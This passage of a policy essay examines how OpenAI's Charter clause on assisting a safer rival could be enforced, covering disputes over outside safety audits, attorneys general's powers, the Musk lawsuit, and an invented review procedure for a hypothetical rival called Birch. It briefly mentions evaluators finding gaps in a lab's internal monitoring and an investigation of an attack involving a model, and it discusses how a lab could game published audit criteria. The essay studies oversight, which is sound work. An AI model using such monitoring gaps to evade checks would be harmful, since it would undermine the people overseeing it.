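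Apollo and OpenAI entered a public dispute less than three weeks after the pilots were announced. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training", and that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. The limits could leave Apollo unable to reach a definitive finding, according to *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026).

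OpenAI's announcement, as Mowshowitz quotes it, promised access to "selected public and unreleased models and training checkpoints" in the first stage. The plural "models" supports Apollo Research's side, but "selected" gives OpenAI some discretion over which ones to share. Outsiders could judge the dispute properly if the two sides published the detailed scope they agreed on and a list of the access OpenAI has granted so far. Outsiders know about the dispute partly because Apollo insisted on the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work.

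Anthropic decides what to redact from its risk reports, but it has let an outside reviewer, METR, see and comment on what it removed. METR (2025) found the redactions in Anthropic's first sabotage report justified on balance. When METR (2026) reviewed the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6, it read the unredacted version and assessed Anthropic's redaction decisions against four criteria. Readers can't see the redacted passages, but they learn whether an independent reviewer thought the redactions were reasonable.

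Public scorecards can also let companies explain themselves before a panel grades them. The Future of Life Institute (2025) published companies' answers to its questionnaire side by side. The Chinese developer Zhipu, now called Z.ai, answered that it had an internal plan for keeping AGI under control but preferred not to release it, because its models had not reached that level. Answering a questionnaire before grading is less useful to a company than a chance to correct a draft grade.

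The *OpenAI Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, a university research centre that scores AI companies, is much easier to dispute than a C+ that averages several experts' confidential grades. It lists OpenAI's disclosures beside the scorer's reason for awarding each point. For example, OpenAI earned a point for naming its web crawler and explaining how websites can opt out. A company that lost a point could reply to the scorer's reason.

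Two proposals would make evaluators' findings easier to challenge. GovAI recommends that developers publish which of an evaluator's recommendations they will adopt, and then report on their progress. The AI Evaluator Forum asks companies to let evaluators disclose where they disagree with one another and with the company's staff. A competitor could then see which parts of a favourable finding were in doubt.

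### Who could take a refusal to court

If OpenAI refused to assist Birch, the attorneys general of California and Delaware would have the clearest route to court. Both obtained promises about the Charter before they let OpenAI restructure in October 2025.

In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI agrees that its for-profit company, a public benefit corporation (PBC), will publish the Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". The San Francisco Superior Court would resolve any dispute, and the agreement lasts until both sides agree in writing to end it.

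The literal duty, however, is to publish the Charter. A court could easily decide whether OpenAI had removed the Charter from its website. To decide whether OpenAI had wrongly refused Birch, the court would have to hold that OpenAI must also follow the published principles, and then work out what "value-aligned" means. The court seems more likely to order OpenAI to consider Birch's case properly and give reasons than to order it to hand over computers.

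Delaware's condition is closer to a duty to follow the Charter. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a commitment by OpenAI to use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission. Delaware's attorney general also represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, whom the department identifies as "all of humanity". She therefore represents everyone who would benefit from a safer race, but they can't direct her actions.

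Officials might not find out about a refusal. OpenAI must give California 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change in who controls the company, so the state would hear about some kinds of merger with Birch in advance. But OpenAI doesn't have to report that it has turned Birch down, and edits to the Charter aren't among the changes that require notice. California's officials could ask at their quarterly meetings with senior staff.

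Attorneys general might also be reluctant to act. The California agreement records that OpenAI generates thousands of jobs and more than a billion dollars of economic benefit for the state each year, and it commits the company to keeping its headquarters there. An attorney general who forced OpenAI to stop competing would put some of that at risk. That risk is the private cost *C*, borne here by a state instead of a competitor.

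Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI shows some of the difficulties private plaintiffs face. Musk, a co-founder who gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years, accused its leaders of turning a charity into a money-making business. In May 2026 nine jurors took about two hours to find that he had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Their verdict was advisory, and the judge accepted it. The time limits were three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to the Free Press Journal.

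The jury answered only the questions about timing, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) points out. The verdict therefore didn't settle whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises, and a court can't use it to interpret the assist clause. Musk announced an appeal. Fortune (2026) reported that the judge suggested Musk would struggle, because the timing was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury.

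Time limits would be a problem for anyone challenging a refusal under the assist clause, because OpenAI never has to announce that it has considered a rival. A plaintiff and a court could disagree about when the refusal happened, and so about when the time limit began. A dated, written verdict would settle both dates.

Shareholders might also be able to sue. Delaware law lets those who together own at least 2 per cent of a public benefit corporation go to court to enforce its directors' duty to balance profit against the public benefit. At OpenAI's October 2025 valuation, a 2 per cent stake was worth about $10 billion. Once a company is listed on a national exchange, $2 million of shares is enough, so OpenAI's planned flotation would allow many more people to sue. But they would have to connect the refusal to duties in the company's certificate, which doesn't contain the Charter. Few investors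 would sue to make their own company stop competing.

Birch itself could probably only speak publicly, because it has no contract with OpenAI and isn't a party to either state's agreement. Evaluators, campaigners and most employees would probably be limited in the same way, although they can try to persuade someone with standing to act. In May 2026 the group behind *OpenAI Report Card* wrote to California's attorney general that OpenAI's board structure lacked sufficient safeguards for independent oversight. His office later announced an investigation into the Hugging Face attack, which shows it is willing to examine OpenAI's conduct.

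### The assist clause with a procedure attached

OpenAI could remove much of this uncertainty by adopting a procedure before it needs one. Suppose it does, and an invented rival called Birch then asks for its help. The rules and the case that follow are also invented, but they rely on people and powers OpenAI already has.

The Safety and Security Committee is a plausible judge because its duty is to the mission, but in November 2025 three of its four members also sat on the company's board. One of them, Adam D'Angelo, owns equity in Cerebras, a chip company with a $20 billion OpenAI contract, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. A better panel would be Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, the two Foundation directors who don't sit on the company's board, plus a third member from outside.

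The Foundation would have to delegate the decision to this panel in advance, and could enforce a verdict through its power to remove the company's directors. Under the California Attorney General's agreement, the company must supply, free of charge, the staff and services that the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission, and the Foundation's board decides what is reasonable if the two disagree. The panel should still use outside evaluators for the evidence about Birch, since OpenAI's employees would otherwise be judging a competitor.

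OpenAI publishes three criteria before any rival applies:

- Two of three outside forecasters give Birch a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years, and expect it to get there before OpenAI.
- An evaluator verifies five listed claims about Birch's monitoring, security, testing, handling of incidents and ability to stop a training run.
- An outside body can stop Birch even after it has built AGI, and neither Birch's managers nor its investors can dismiss that body.

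The panel must be 80 per cent confident that Birch is trustworthy before OpenAI lends it safety and security staff, and 95 per cent confident before OpenAI stops competing and hands over computing power.

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | Birch applies, with evidence for each criterion |
| 14 | Panel members declare their interests, and either company may object to a member |
| 30 | The panel decides whether the application is strong enough to investigate |
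| 30–120 | Evaluators work inside Birch, lawyers read its ownership agreements, and forecasters make their estimates |
| 120–141 | Birch and OpenAI reply to the draft findings |
| 165 | The panel publishes its verdict and reasons, and sends both attorneys general a copy |
| 195 | Last day to appeal |
| 240 | Three arbitrators decide the appeal |
| 420 | The panel reviews the verdict |

The evaluators' draft states that 12 of Birch's 400 large training runs had no monitoring. Birch replies that 9 of them were duplicate entries in its records. The evaluators confirm this and correct the number to 3, which is within the published limit.

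On day 165 the panel finds that Birch meets the first two criteria but fails the third, because its investors can dismiss the trustees who are supposed to restrain it. The panel also holds Birch's refusal to sell to the military against it. Birch appeals to three arbitrators. Each company chooses one, and those two choose the third. The arbitrators strike out the point about the military because it wasn't among the published criteria, but they uphold the panel's decision against Birch because of the trustees.

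Birch has lost, but it knows exactly what to change, and on day 300 it removes the investors' power to dismiss the trustees. At the review on day 420, the panel is 85 per cent confident in Birch, so OpenAI must lend Birch safety and security staff but may keep competing.

If the panel had approved Birch on day 165, Birch would have had no reason to appeal. The rules therefore let OpenAI or either attorney general appeal an approval, and let employees and other developers submit evidence before the verdict. Lawyers would also have to check that any agreement between OpenAI and Birch complied with antitrust law.

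### Secrets, speed and gaming

Birch might worry that its secrets would leak to OpenAI. GovAI suggests several protections. The evaluators could work on Birch's premises, under supervision and away from unrelated projects, and take only limited information out. Birch could vet them and require a cooling-off period before they worked for a competitor.

A reviewer can publish its reasons without revealing the secrets it was shown. When METR reviewed Anthropic's argument about automated research, it could read five passages that the public couldn't and received answers to more than two dozen questions, and it still published a clear conclusion.

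The timing criterion is harder to protect. A finding that Birch is close to AGI and ahead of OpenAI would give competitors information that, according to the racing model, may be dangerous for them to have. The panel could reduce the risk by judging safety and ownership first and asking the forecasters last, so that a rival that failed on other grounds wouldn't have to reveal its progress. But once OpenAI started sending staff to Birch, anyone could guess that Birch was close to AGI.

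The second worry is that the process could be too slow. In the example, Birch gets its first help on day 420 of a two-year forecast, which leaves 310 days, and AGI could easily arrive sooner than forecast. Ordinary litigation would be even slower. Musk filed his federal suit in August 2024, and it was May 2026 before a jury decided that he had sued too late.

OpenAI and Birch could do much of the work before the trigger. Under the continuous assessment that GovAI recommends, evaluators would already know Birch's systems. If lawyers had also read Birch's agreements, the investigation might take 30 days instead of 90. Letting Birch request an early review after it changed its trustees' powers could save up to another 120 days. The rules should also send a case straight to the arbitrators if the panel misses a deadline, because OpenAI could otherwise refuse by delaying.

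Evaluators can sometimes work much faster than this, but they may have to accept weaker evidence. GovAI notes that METR's three-week exercise at Anthropic found several previously unknown vulnerabilities in the company's internal monitoring. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, later spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. They couldn't question the model involved, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. An investigation that short might be enough to decide whether to lend Birch security engineers, but not whether to give it OpenAI's computers.

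Publishing the criteria also lets Birch game them by doing only what it needs to pass. This matters less for the safety criterion, because good monitoring works whatever Birch's motive for installing it. The evaluators can publish the standard while keeping the details of their checks secret. Suppose the standard requires 200 controls, and Birch has installed only 150. If the evaluators test 20 at random, the chance that all 20 are installed is below 1 per cent. If Birch knew which 20 they would test, it could pass every time. GovAI also lists unannounced visits as an option.

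Secret criteria would be harder for Birch to game, but they would also let OpenAI change the standard to suit the result it wanted.

Gaming is most dangerous under the ownership criterion. Birch's investors could give up their power over the trustees to win OpenAI's help, then try to regain that power once Birch had built AGI. OpenAI could require the trustees to approve any change to their own powers. It could also withdraw its staff if Birch broke the agreement, but it couldn't take back methods Birch had already learned.
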